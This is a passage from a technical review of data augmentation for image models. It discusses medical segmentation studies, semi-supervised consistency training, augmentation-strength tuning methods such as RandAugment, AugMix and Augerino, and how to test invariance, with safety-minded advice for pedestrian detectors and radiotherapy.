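All three invariant designs beat an ordinary network trained without flips. But on small and medium data sets, an ordinary network trained with random flips beat all three, and they caught up only as the number of images grew.

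Geiping and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness. Because random augmentation rarely produces the same version of an image twice, training updates stay varied for longer, and the network tends to end up with weights that can shift slightly without raising the loss much. On their measure of this flatness, a network trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation scored 11.4, and one trained with random flips and crops scored 16.3. When they instead prepared four flipped and cropped copies of each image in advance and used all four together at every step, the score was only 8.2. Flatter solutions often work better on new images, but the experiment shows only a correlation, not that flatness caused the gain.

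In another test, each class consisted of rotated versions of a single photograph. Training with random crops greatly improved accuracy, even though no test image was cropped. An augmentation can therefore help without resembling anything the system will encounter, if it keeps the label correct. This weakens the case for matching every transformation to the operating conditions, at least when data is scarce.

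### Medical studies with few patients

Medical data sets are often hundreds of times smaller than CINIC-10, and several scans may come from one patient. Ten scans of one person contain less variety than one scan from each of ten people, so estimates of how many labelled images augmentation can replace can be misleading.

Lunardo, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *How much data do you need?*, came closest to measuring the two curves for medical outlines. They had 58 MRI scans of 12 men with prostate cancer (their discussion section gives the total as 48). They trained nnU-Net with and without its default augmentations on seven sets, ranging from 46 scans of eight men down to 6 scans of two. They tested the models on 12 scans of the other four men.

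Going from 6 scans to 12 raised the Dice score for every organ, with the smallest gain for the rectum (0.09) and the largest for the bladder (0.30). Beyond that, more scans helped only slightly. With all 46 scans, the scores were 0.90 for the prostate, 0.85 for the seminal vesicles, 0.88 for the rectum and 0.97 for the bladder.

Augmentation helped most when the networks were trained on 6 scans. The paper concludes that it improved performance at every training-set size, but its results describe the networks trained with and without augmentation as similar from 12 scans upwards. Extra scans helped less with augmentation. Between 12 and 46 scans, one measure of prostate boundary error fell by 0.48 mm without augmentation and by 0.20 mm with it.

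These differences are small for a test on four men. On a similar measure, the rectum outlines were better after training on 23 scans than on 46, which suggests that chance played a large part. All the scans also came from one machine, so intensity augmentation could do little to help. In the heart-scan experiments by Full and colleagues, simple augmentations raised the Dice score by at least 0.25 even with 50 patients, so the number of patients alone doesn't determine how much augmentation helps.

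In *A robust auto-contouring and data augmentation pipeline for adaptive MRI-guided radiotherapy*, Shojaei, Eiben and colleagues (2025) had 43 scans of 10 patients with pancreatic cancer and needed to outline eight nearby organs. They trained nnU-Net with conventional augmentation, including noise, contrast changes and elastic deformation, then tried adding two kinds of new training scan.

The first kind came from organ-guided deformation. A program took each organ in turn, moved it by up to 40 mm, enlarged or shrank it, and bent the surrounding tissue to fit. This turned 43 scans into 430. The second kind came from a generative network that learned to turn CT scans into MRI-like images. The team applied it to 325 pediatric CT scans that already had expert outlines, then trained nnU-Net on the results and, briefly, on real MRI scans.

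| | Conventional only | With generated scans | With organ-guided deformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Mean distance between outlines | 3.9 mm | 3.4 mm | 3.1 mm |
| Dice, duodenum | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Dice, small bowel | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Dice, left kidney | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Training time | 5 hours | About 6 days | 8 hours |

Both additions significantly improved the mean Dice score, but the difference between them was not significant. Deformation is still the better choice on this evidence because it took far less computing and did not require 325 extra labelled scans.

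The size of the gain is less certain. Shojaei and colleagues compared the methods only on the split of the data where the original network did best. They also trained for longer with the new scans, which may account for some of the improvement. The generative network learned from all 43 MRI scans, including those of the test patients. The deformation program also made altered copies of all 43, so copies of test scans may have ended up in the training set, which would inflate the score.

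The team also calculated how the errors would affect the estimated radiation dose, but for only one scan. With conventional augmentation, the near-maximum dose to the duodenum was off by 13.9%, and deformation cut this to 2.7%. For the left kidney, the Dice score rose by 0.14, but the error in the near-maximum dose was below 0.1% with either method because the kidney lay farther from the tumour. Under an exchange rate based on average Dice, both improvements would count as saved labels, although only the one for the duodenum would matter much to this patient.

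Augmentation can still help when the data set is larger. In *Automated Detection and Segmentation of Ascending Aorta Dilation*, Aghayeva, Abdi and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net on 400 chest CT scans to outline the first part of the aorta, which can tear if it becomes too wide. Augmentation with rotation, flips, scaling, elastic deformation, noise and changes in brightness and contrast raised the Dice score from 86.4% to 93.2% and IoU from 84.2% to 88.5%.

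The results are hard to interpret, partly because the paper reports a headline Dice score of 99.2% but doesn't explain why the augmented network in this comparison scored 6 points lower. Without augmentation, the average Dice score (86.4%) and average IoU (84.2%) are also oddly close. A single outline with a Dice score of 86.4% has an IoU of 76%, so the higher average IoU is possible only if most outlines were nearly perfect and some missed the aorta almost completely. If so, augmentation mainly prevented those misses, which would matter more to patients than a uniform gain of 7 points. The team did not test the network on scans from outside the original collection.

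Some popular augmentations can lower accuracy when few labels are available. *ABO-Med* (2026) tested three of them on medical image classification: Mixup, which blends two images; CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another; and Cutout, which blanks out a patch. They helped in some settings on microscope images of breast tissue but generally lowered accuracy on cervical cells and skin lesions. Augmentations chosen separately for each kind of image did best on all three data sets. The paper itself proposed those augmentations, so an independent test would be useful.

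### Learning transformations from unlabelled scans

Hospitals usually have many more scans than outlines. The unlabelled scans can show how anatomy and image appearance vary, whereas the 40 mm limit in the pancreas study was only a guess at that variation.

In 2019, Amy Zhao and colleagues described a method that needs only one labelled brain scan. One network learns to warp the labelled scan to match the shape of each unlabelled scan. A second learns the remaining differences in brightness. To make a training example, the program takes the warp from one unlabelled scan and the brightness changes from another, and applies both to the labelled scan. It applies only the warp to the label map. With 100 unlabelled scans, this gives 10,000 combinations.

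*Semi-supervised Task-driven Data Augmentation for Medical Image Segmentation*, by Chaitanya and colleagues, uses networks that generate new warps and brightness changes instead of reusing those between existing scans. These generators are trained mainly to produce images that are hard to tell from real unlabelled scans and that help the segmentation network perform well. A further term in the loss rewards large changes, since otherwise the generators could produce realistic images by leaving every scan almost unchanged.

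Like SynthSeg's deformations, a learned warp cannot add a tumour that is missing from the original scans. If a warp aligns two brains badly, the generated image may still look convincing even though its outline follows the wrong tissue. A generator trained to imitate typical scans is also unlikely to produce the unusual anatomy on which a segmentation network is most likely to fail.

### Consistent predictions on unlabelled images

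Another use of unlabelled images is to train the model to give the same answer for different altered versions of each one. *Knowledge Consultation for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes FixMatch, a method from 2020, as an important example. FixMatch makes a mildly altered version $w(u)$ of an unlabelled image $u$ and a strongly altered version $s(u)$. The model's most probable class for the mild version, $\hat y$, becomes a provisional label, or pseudo-label, for the strong one. The loss is

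$$\ell(u) = \begin{cases} -\log p(\hat y \mid s(u)) & \text{if } p(\hat y \mid w(u)) \ge \tau, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the threshold $\tau$ is 0.95 and the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.97 on the mild version but 0.60 on the strong one. The loss is 0.51, and training raises the probability on the strong version. If the probability on the mild version had been 0.80, the program would have skipped the image. Two successors change the threshold. FlexMatch sets one for each class so that difficult classes are not left out, and SoftMatch replaces the cut-off with gradual weights.

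As in ordinary augmentation, the label has to stay correct under each transformation, but with FixMatch it may be wrong from the start. If the model is confident that a dark street is empty when a pedestrian is there, FixMatch trains it to miss that pedestrian in every altered version too. Nobody has labelled the image, so nothing in training corrects the mistake.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained model

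Developers with few labels now often take a large vision model that has already learned from millions of images and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on their own task. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether FixMatch and its successors still help in this situation. They used CLIP, which was pretrained on images with captions, and DINOv2, which was pretrained on images alone. They tested both on six tasks, with two amounts of labelled data for each task. The table gives the average accuracy with LoRA, a method that trains small additions to the model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged.

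| Training method | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 50.2% |
| Self-training on several models' votes | 60.5% | 61.2% |

Adding consistency training on unlabelled images lowered DINOv2's average in all three cases. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP and DINOv2 in different ways, combined the resulting models' votes to label each unlabelled image, and trained a new model on those labels. Unlabelled data was therefore still useful, but agreement among different models was a better source of labels than one model's agreement with itself.

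Results on individual datasets differ greatly from the averages. On satellite images with two labels per class, SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 72.1% to 83.7%. On photographs of the retina with 80 labels for each of five classes, FixMatch lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 48.0% to 41.2%, and voting raised it to 52.5%, which is still far too low for a clinic. When sorting road scenes into four distance classes, DINOv2 reached 71.7% with 40 labelled images alone and 42.9% when FixMatch was added. But another set of runs with labelled images alone reached only 54.0%, so results from so few labels can vary widely.

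These experiments compare ways of using unlabelled images and don't isolate the effect of augmentation on fine-tuning. Several recent studies do, and they disagree:

- *PULSE* (2025) fine-tuned DINOv2 to outline parts of the heart. Without augmentation, the Dice score was below 60%, and strong augmentation generalised better than weak.
- *Towards Better Ultrasound Video Segmentation Foundation Model* (2025) fine-tuned SAM2, a pretrained model for outlining objects in video. Augmentation had a "generally positive but modest" effect, smaller than that of more training data.
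- *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) found that strong augmentation during fine-tuning lowered scores, both on validation images and on data sets the model had not trained on. It kept only brightness changes of up to 5% and random inversion of light and dark.

Augmentation can therefore still add a lot to a pretrained model, but a developer can't assume that it will. One possible reason it sometimes doesn't is that some of these models were already pretrained with heavy augmentation. The cell model's pretraining used crops as small as 5% of the image, mirroring, blur, and brightness and contrast changes of up to 40%. This kind of pretraining is a form of consistency training, since it rewards matching outputs for different views of one image. Further strong augmentation may then bring few benefits while still producing unrealistic images, much as TrivialAug lost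 its value on large data sets. The heart results don't fit this explanation, since DINOv2 was also pretrained this way. Heart scans may be too different from the photographs it learned from.

Augmentation can also alter the features a pretrained model computes from an image, instead of the image itself. *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) tried this on heart scans with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. Altering the features generally gave better Dice scores (a measure of overlap) than altering the images, but it did not always give the smallest boundary errors. The paper suggests that the alterations add noise that makes fine edges harder to locate. In radiotherapy, where a few millimetres at the edge of an organ can change its dose, larger boundary errors could outweigh a better Dice score.

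*DINO-MX* (2025) observes that most studies of pretrained medical models provide little evidence about different augmentations, and that most developers use whichever ones their software supplies. Developers can test the effect of augmentation directly with the method of Geiping and colleagues, by fine-tuning the model on a quarter, a half and all of the labelled patients, with and without augmentation, and checking whether the gap between the two performance curves persists. With only a few dozen patients, each point needs several runs on different selections of patients, or the differences between patients may hide the effect of augmentation.

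## Choosing the strength and mix of augmentations

After choosing which transformations to use, a developer must also decide how strong to make them, how often to apply them and how many to combine. Rotating training images by up to 1° produces near-copies from which a model learns almost nothing new, while rotating street scenes by up to 180° produces unrealistic pictures and some wrong labels. The best setting is usually in between and depends on the model and the amount of data.

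### Affinity and diversity

Gontijo-Lopes, Smullin and colleagues (2021), in *Tradeoffs in Data Augmentation*, proposed one measure for each side of this trade-off. Affinity shows how well a model trained without the augmentation copes with the altered images. To compute it, a developer trains a model on unaltered images, alters each validation image once, and compares the model's accuracy on the two versions:

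$$\text{affinity} = \frac{\text{accuracy on altered validation images}}{\text{accuracy on original validation images}}.$$

If the model classifies 90% of the original images and 72% of the altered images correctly, the affinity is 72/90, or 0.8. The same trained model can be used to measure the affinity of any number of augmentations.

Diversity shows how hard the altered images are to fit:

$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\text{final training loss with augmentation}}{\text{final training loss without it}}.$$

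Losses of 0.15 and 0.05 give a diversity of 3. Measuring diversity requires a separate training run for each augmentation, which takes as much compute as measuring the final accuracy directly, so diversity is more useful for explaining results than for finding a good setting. The loss after ten passes through the data can be used instead of the final loss, since it takes less compute and the two correlate well.

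Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured the affinity and diversity of more than 200 augmentations on each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Neither measure alone predicted accuracy. Among augmentations that were similar on one measure, those that scored higher on the other gave better accuracy. When the researchers raised the share of images rotated by 60° from 10% to 90%, affinity fell steadily, but accuracy peaked at an intermediate share.

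They also compared augmentations in pairs. In 99.1% of pairs on CIFAR-10 and 97.5% on ImageNet, the more accurate augmentation had higher affinity, higher diversity or both. This test is easier to pass than it looks, because *DivAug* (2021) found a partial trade-off between the two measures. If one always fell when the other rose, every pair would pass regardless of accuracy. However, *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) cites several later experiments in which augmentations with both high affinity and high diversity worked best.

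An augmentation with low affinity can still improve accuracy. Rotating half the CIFAR-10 images by 45° had an affinity below 0.83 but raised accuracy by more than 2 points. The model may fail on altered images because their labels are now wrong, or because it has not yet learned to ignore a change that it should. High affinity can also hide wrong labels. If a traffic-light model already ignores hue, turning red lights green while keeping the label "red" gives an affinity near 1 even though every label is wrong, so someone still has to look at the images.

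### A bound on the generalisation gap

Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, analysed the trade-off mathematically. They bound the generalisation gap, which is the expected difference between a model's loss on new, unaltered data and its loss on the augmented training set. With $m$ examples and $n$ altered copies of each,

$$|\text{gap}| \le R\left(\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathcal{D}\,\|\,\mathcal{D}')} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{m}I(S;W)} + \tfrac{1}{m}\,\mathbb{E}_S\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}I^{Z_i}(E;W)}\right).$$

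The first term uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the augmented data distribution $\mathcal{D}'$ is from the original $\mathcal{D}$. The second measures how much information the trained weights $W$ contain about the training set $S$, and so how much the model has memorised. The third measures how much the weights depend on the particular transformations $E$ that the program happened to draw, given each example $Z_i$.

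The theorem assumes that examples are independent and that the loss is sub-Gaussian, meaning extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution with standard deviation $R$. Any loss with a fixed minimum and maximum is sub-Gaussian. The theorem also assumes that the transformations do not change the labels.

Bouyahia and colleagues measure augmentation strength by the group diameter, the largest average distance that the transformations move any example. The first term has an upper limit that rises with the diameter, provided that the data density varies smoothly under the transformations and the augmented density never gets close to zero. The third term has a similar limit if small changes to an image cause only small changes in the trained weights.

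The benefit of stronger augmentation should appear in the second term, but the paper gives no explicit formula for that term as a function of the diameter. The paper proves that averaging over transformations never increases memorisation, but the proof assumes that the transformations leave the data distribution unchanged. Under that assumption, the first term is zero and there is no trade-off.

In one fully worked case, a program estimates the mean of normally distributed data after adding random noise. Stronger noise raises the first and third terms of the bound and lowers the second, as expected. But the benefit can be tiny. With 100 one-dimensional examples and no other source of randomness, the second term is only $0.10R$ before augmentation, while adding noise with the same variance as the data raises the first term from zero to $0.44R$. In tests on handwritten digits and pictures of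 clothes, the bound also rose steadily with the strength of rotation and shifting, and the measured gap rose with it.

The theorem therefore explains why strong augmentation can widen the gap, but it does not identify the best strength. A model with a small gap can still have a large error, since a model that gives every image the same answer has no gap. The divergence also includes every change in the data, even changes that do not affect the answer. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues showed this with two clusters of points. Moving the clusters parallel to the boundary between the classes increased the divergence but left affinity unchanged.

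### Hand-set ranges and random policies

Developers set most of the ranges in the earlier sections, including nnU-Net's, by hand. This works well when they know what limits the range, such as how far a camera tilts. Setting many transformations together is harder because ten transformations with three possible strengths each allow 59,049 combinations. AutoAugment, from 2019, searched such combinations automatically, but needed more than half a year of computing on one graphics processor to produce a CIFAR-10 classifier.

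*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduces the search to two numbers, $N$ and $M$. For each image, the program picks $N$ transformations at random from a list of 14 and applies them all at strength $M$, a position on a common scale that the program converts into degrees, pixels or a brightness factor. The developer tries a few values of each and keeps the pair that scores best on held-out images. Cubuk and colleagues tried only eight pairs for one CIFAR-100 network. On ImageNet, RandAugment raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.6%, the same accuracy as with AutoAugment. It also improved object detection by 0.010 to 0.013 mAP.

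Tuning augmentation strength on a small sample to save time can give the wrong value. On CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues found that the best strength rose with the size of the network and of the training set. Small training sets gained more from augmentation but needed it to be milder, perhaps because heavy distortion obscures the little information they contain.

*TrivialAugment* (Müller and Hutter, 2021) removed the search. Its method, which Geiping and colleagues tested as TrivialAug, applies one random transformation to each image at a random strength. On CIFAR-10, it reached 96.62% accuracy in one training run, whereas an exhaustive search over 90 RandAugment settings took 91 runs and reached 96.42%. Differences this small matter less than the saving in computing. However, the method did not work on object detection without further tuning, so a developer of a pedestrian detector cannot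 rely on its defaults.

TrivialAugment also still depends on a list of transformations and ranges that people chose. Adding flips, blur and smoothing to one such list lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 98.04% to 97.63%. The wide ranges that worked best on CIFAR-100 would be unsafe for many road scenes:

| Transformation | Usual range | Wide range | Effect at the wide limit |
|---|---|---|---|
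| Rotation | Up to 30° | Up to 135° | An arrow points somewhere else |
| Colour strength (1 = unchanged) | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.01 to 2 | Red and green lamps both look grey |
| Brightness (1 = unchanged) | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.01 to 2 | Pedestrians disappear into black |
| Sideways shift | Up to 10 pixels | Up to 32 pixels | A 32-pixel image moves entirely out of frame |

A developer should therefore remove unsuitable transformations and shorten the ranges before letting a program choose at random.

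### AugMix

Applying several transformations in a row gives more variety, but the image soon becomes unrecognisable. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, kept the variety by blending several lightly altered versions with the original. With their default settings, the program does the following for each training image $x$:

1. It builds three chains, each of one to three random operations, such as a rotation followed by a shift. It draws a new strength for each operation that has one.
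2. It runs $x$ through each chain separately, which gives three altered images.
3. It draws three random weights that add up to 1 and takes the weighted average of the altered images, pixel by pixel. Call the result $x_{\text{aug}}$.
4. It draws a random number $b$ between 0 and 1 and blends in the original: $x_{\text{mix}} = b\,x + (1-b)\,x_{\text{aug}}$.
5. It repeats steps 1 to 4 to make a second mixed image.
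6. It runs the original and both mixed images through the model, which gives three sets of class probabilities, $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$.
7. It adjusts the model to lower the loss $L(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0, p_1, p_2)$, where $y$ is the label and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second part.

JS stands for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which penalises disagreement between the three predictions. With $M$ as their average,

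$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1\|M) + \mathrm{KL}(p_2\|M)\big).$$

If the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9 on the original and 0.6 on both mixed images, and the rest to "no pedestrian", the divergence is about 0.054. It is zero when all three predictions agree. Only the prediction for the original image is compared directly with the label, but a mixed image that shows something else still does harm, because the loss pulls its prediction towards the original's.

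Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, simulated weather and other corruptions. AugMix reduced the average error across four networks from 29.0% with standard training to 12.5%. They excluded noise, blur and changes to contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness from the augmentations so that training would not include the test corruptions.

AugMix needs changes before it can train a model that draws boxes or outlines. If one chain shifts a pedestrian by 10 pixels, the mixed image shows a second, fainter pedestrian beside the first, and no single outline fits both. A developer can avoid this by using only operations that leave every object in place.

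### Learning the range during training

A program can also adjust the range of a transformation while it trains the model. The Bayesian method of Matymov and colleagues does this, as does Augerino, a simpler method that Benton, Finzi and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks*, introduced. For rotation, Augerino draws a random number $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1 and rotates the image by $\theta\epsilon$. Since the angle depends smoothly on $\theta$, training can adjust the range $\theta$ together with the network's weights $w$, by lowering

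$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\, L\big(f_w(R_{\theta\epsilon}x), y\big) - \lambda\theta^2 .$$

Here $R_{\theta\epsilon}$ is the rotation. The second part rewards a wider range. Without it, the loss would not favor widening the range, because a network can usually fit unrotated images at least as well as rotated ones. While the labels remain correct, the loss barely changes with $\theta$, so even a small reward widens the range. Once rotation starts to make labels wrong, the loss rises sharply and the widening stops. To make a prediction, Augerino averages the model's predictions over several random rotations of the input.

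Benton and colleagues use the digit 6 to illustrate where the learned range of rotations stops. If the 6s in the training set already lean by up to 45° either way, rotating them by up to another 45° keeps them all within 90° of upright. Larger rotations would make some look more like 9s, so the learned range stops at about 45°. If the training digits were all upright, the same reasoning would allow rotations of up to about 90°.

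One test of this geometry used pictures of two video-game characters, both upright and upside down, tilted by up to 45°. The network had to name the character and tell which way up it was. Whether the initial range of rotations was too wide or too narrow, training brought it to about 45°. In another test, the network had to report the angle of a rotated face, and the range shrank almost to zero, as it should.

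On CIFAR-10, Augerino reached 93.8% accuracy with four altered copies of each image, compared with 92.6% for a standard fixed set of augmentations. With one copy it reached only 92.2%, so the learned ranges alone do not explain the gain.

AugNet, which Rommel, Moreau and Gramfort (2022), in *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers*, proposed, also learns which transformation to use. Each of its augmentation layers outputs a weighted average of several altered images:

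$$\sum_q w_q\, T_q(x;\mu_q).$$

AugNet gives each transformation $T_q$ a strength $\mu_q$ and a weight $w_q$, with the weights adding up to 1. The training loss rewards large products of weight and strength. When Rommel and colleagues rewarded strength alone, training put nearly all the weight on a near-zero sideways shift and raised the strength of transformations with almost no weight. When they rewarded the product, AugNet selected rotation from five geometric transformations in the video-game test and learned the correct range. It also works on data other than images, such as brain recordings from sleeping people.

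Both methods can choose too narrow a range. Without a reward for wider ranges, AugNet's rotation range collapsed to zero. Difficult images could also narrow the range, even when their labels are correct. For example, a pedestrian in a very dark image raises the training loss, so the learned brightness range may not include the darkness the car will encounter at night.

A learned augmentation range can become too wide if the reward for width is very large, or if the training data lack examples that would limit it. The loss does not penalize turning a 6 upside down if the training set has no 9s, or mirroring road signs if the set has right arrows but no left arrows. Rare classes limit the range only weakly, because training lowers an average loss. In a safety-relevant system, people should therefore use their judgement to set upper limits on the learned range, and compare it with the conditions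 expected in use.

### A tuning procedure for a safety-relevant component

The following procedure combines these findings with the earlier evidence on class-level harm.

1. **Divide the data by source.** Use some hospitals for training, others for validation and at least one more for the final test. For a car, separate cities, seasons, cameras or weather conditions in the same way. If scans from one hospital appear in all three sets, the scores won't show how the model copes with a new hospital.
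2. **Set limits by hand.** Apply the limits from the operating conditions and from human judgement before any tuning starts.
3. **Screen with affinity.** Train one model without the augmentations under study and calculate affinity for each transformation, strength and class. Inspect the images on which the model's answer changed, along with a random sample of the others, to find wrong labels.
4. **Compare a few settings.** Use the full training set and the network intended for use, since the best strength depends on both. Include a version without augmentation, and train each setting several times to see how much the results vary by chance.
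5. **Choose by site and class.** Set a minimum score for every class whose errors can injure someone, at every validation site. Among the settings that meet those minimums, choose the one with the best result at its worst site.
6. **Fix the settings, then run the final test.** If the model fails and the developer changes the augmentation in response, those test data have become validation data, and the next version needs a new test set.

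Step 5 can lead to a different choice than going by the average would. In this invented example, a developer compares three augmentation strengths for a detector and requires pedestrian recall of at least 0.75 at night.

| Strength | mAP by day, city A | mAP at night, city B | Average mAP | Pedestrian recall at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Medium | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
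| Strong | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

Strong augmentation has the best average and the best mAP at night, but only medium augmentation meets the requirement for pedestrians.

Step 6 needs a separate test set because the best validation score among many settings tends to be inflated by chance. Suppose that 24 settings are equally good and that chance moves each validation score by a standard deviation of one point. The highest score will then be about two points too high on average. The conditions in the final test must also be left out of the augmentation list, as they were in the AugMix experiments. A developer who adds simulated fog after seeing a model fail in fog may well improve the product, but can no longer use that fog test as evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar conditions.

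## Checking invariance within the trained range

Training a detector on randomly rotated images does not guarantee that it works at every angle in the range, so a developer has to test for failures at particular angles. The same model can look reliable or unreliable depending on the measure used.

### Measuring changes over an orbit

The test program takes an image, makes many transformed versions within the trained range, and runs the model on each. These versions are a sample of the image's orbit. The developer can then summarise the outputs in several ways:

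- the variance of the output over the orbit, averaged over all images
- the share of images whose prediction never changes
- the worst result over the range, such as the lowest confidence or Dice score for any version of an image

Variance is easy to calculate but can mislead when later software acts on a threshold. Suppose a car brakes for detections with a confidence of at least 0.5. Confidences of 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49 have a variance below 0.0001, yet one of the four views is a miss. Confidences of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.65 have a higher variance, about 0.017, but no misses.

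For classifiers, Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, replace the variance with a measure suited to probabilities. They average the model's class probabilities over the orbit to get $\bar f(x)$, and then calculate how far each version departs from that average:

$$\frac{1}{|D||G|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{g \in G} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(gx)\,\|\,\bar f(x)\big).$$

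Here $D$ is the set of test images, $G$ the set of transformations and KL the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A score of zero means complete invariance.

For a model that draws outlines, the program has to rotate each predicted outline back before comparing it with the outline for the original image. The Dice score between the two measures equivariance. Flips and quarter-turns give the cleanest comparison because they don't blend pixels.

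None of these measures can replace accuracy. Kvinge and colleagues found that untrained networks with random weights gave more invariant class probabilities than networks trained on rotated digits. They suspect that an untrained network barely responds to its input.

### How a 2% miss rate can affect 15% of images

In a hypothetical example, a developer rotates each of 100 pedestrian images to 20 angles and runs a detector on all 2,000 views. The detector misses the pedestrian in 40 views, or 2%. Ten images have two misses each and five have four each, so the detector fails on at least one rotation for 15% of the images.

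The 2% figure does not determine that share. If the detector missed two pedestrians at all 20 angles and no others, the share would be 2%. If no image had more than one miss, it would be 40%. If misses were independent, about 33% of the images would have at least one.

The average predicts the miss rate in use only if the 20 angles occur equally often in use. A car on a sloping road may hold nearly the same tilt for minutes. If the detector misses a pedestrian at that tilt, it may miss them again in the next camera frame.

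Real models show a similar gap. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested the large pretrained model DINOv2 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They shifted the crop taken from each photograph by a few pixels, as happens when a camera turns slightly.

| Largest shift | Class unchanged by a random shift | Class unchanged by every shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 97.6% | 93.5% |
| 3 pixels | 96.7% | 88.5% |
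| 5 pixels | 96.2% | 86.3% |
| 9 pixels | 95.9% | 84.2% |

With shifts of up to 9 pixels, a random shift changes the predicted class about 4% of the time, but for about 16% of the photographs, at least one shift changes it. As the range widens, the random-shift score hardly falls, while the worst-case score falls by 9 points.

DINOv2's features are less stable than its class predictions. Shifman and Weiss used the features to find the picture most similar to a given photograph among 1,300 of the same class. For about 38% of the photographs, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was selected. A developer who builds a new component on these features therefore cannot assume that it will be as stable as the ImageNet classifier.

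### Why one pixel matters

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) found that a one-pixel shift changed the predicted class for up to 30% of images, depending on the network and on how they made the shift. A shift this small should make almost no difference, because convolutional networks are approximately equivariant to shifts and developers usually train them on random crops.

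One cause is subsampling, in which a network keeps only some of the values in a layer to save computation. A feature that falls on a kept position in one image may fall between kept positions after a shift. One of the tested networks had a combined subsampling factor of 60 in each direction, so exact invariance could be expected for only one shift in 3,600.

Blurring before subsampling helps, but the network's nonlinear steps can undo the benefit. Azulay and Weiss give an example with a spike and the same spike shifted by one position. After blurring and keeping every second value, the two signals become (0, 4, 4, 0) and (1, 6, 1, 0), which both sum to 8. A nonlinear step that removes values below 5 then leaves totals of 0 and 6. In their tests on ImageNet networks with added blurring, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class about 15% of the time when the photograph was smaller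 than usual and surrounded by black.

The other cause is the training data. ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for instance, almost all show a centred close-up of the dog's face. Random crops of such pictures teach the network to ignore small shifts of centred close-ups. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest training images. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the predicted class of the images most similar to the training images, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least similar ones.

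More augmentation did not remove this dependence. On CIFAR-10, training on shrunken pictures placed at random on a black background made the network more stable mainly for pictures prepared the same way. A pedestrian detector's test set should therefore include shifted and rotated views of unusual scenes, such as a distant person partly hidden by a sign.

### Invariance on unfamiliar images

Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network that learns to be invariant to rotation on one kind of picture is also invariant on another. They trained simple networks on either handwritten digits or small pictures of clothes, using random quarter-turns, and tested each network on both. On new pictures of the kind used in training, the outputs varied little across the four rotations. But as the digit-trained networks' outputs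 became more stable on rotated digits, they became less stable on rotated clothes.

Lyle and colleagues proved that minimising the augmented loss produces an invariant model when the model is linear and the loss is strictly convex. The proof does not rule out this failure in deep networks, which are not linear, because many different functions can fit the rotated training images while behaving differently on other images.

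Other experiments have found more transfer. Kvinge and colleagues trained convolutional networks on digits rotated in steps of 45° and tested them on several unfamiliar kinds of image. Internal features were much more stable under rotation in these networks than in untrained ones, and only slightly less stable than in networks with built-in rotation equivariance. Kvinge and colleagues describe the generalisation as mild.

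Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi reported the most favourable results in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning* (2024). They pasted cut-out objects onto photographs of nature and trained a separate network for each of 18 transformations, including rotation, blur and hue shifts. They measured invariance as the average distance between a network's features for two versions of one picture, divided by the average distance for two random pictures. Lower scores mean more invariance.

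| Test images | Trained with the transformation | Trained without transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Objects used in training | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Invariance carried over almost completely to new objects, but these were pasted onto the same kind of background. On real photographs, most of the advantage disappeared. The score also averages over random pairs, so it could miss occasional large changes like those Shifman and Weiss found. A developer of driving systems can reasonably expect rotation training on one set of cars to help with another set, but has much less reason to expect it to help with thermal images.

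### Rare classes

A perception component may be trained on thousands of cars in varied lighting but only a few wheelchairs. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) tested whether what a network learns about such variation from common classes helps it with rare ones. They used handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 training examples in the largest class and 5 in the smallest. They made three versions of the data set, randomly varying the characters' rotation in one, background brightness in another and stroke thickness in the third.

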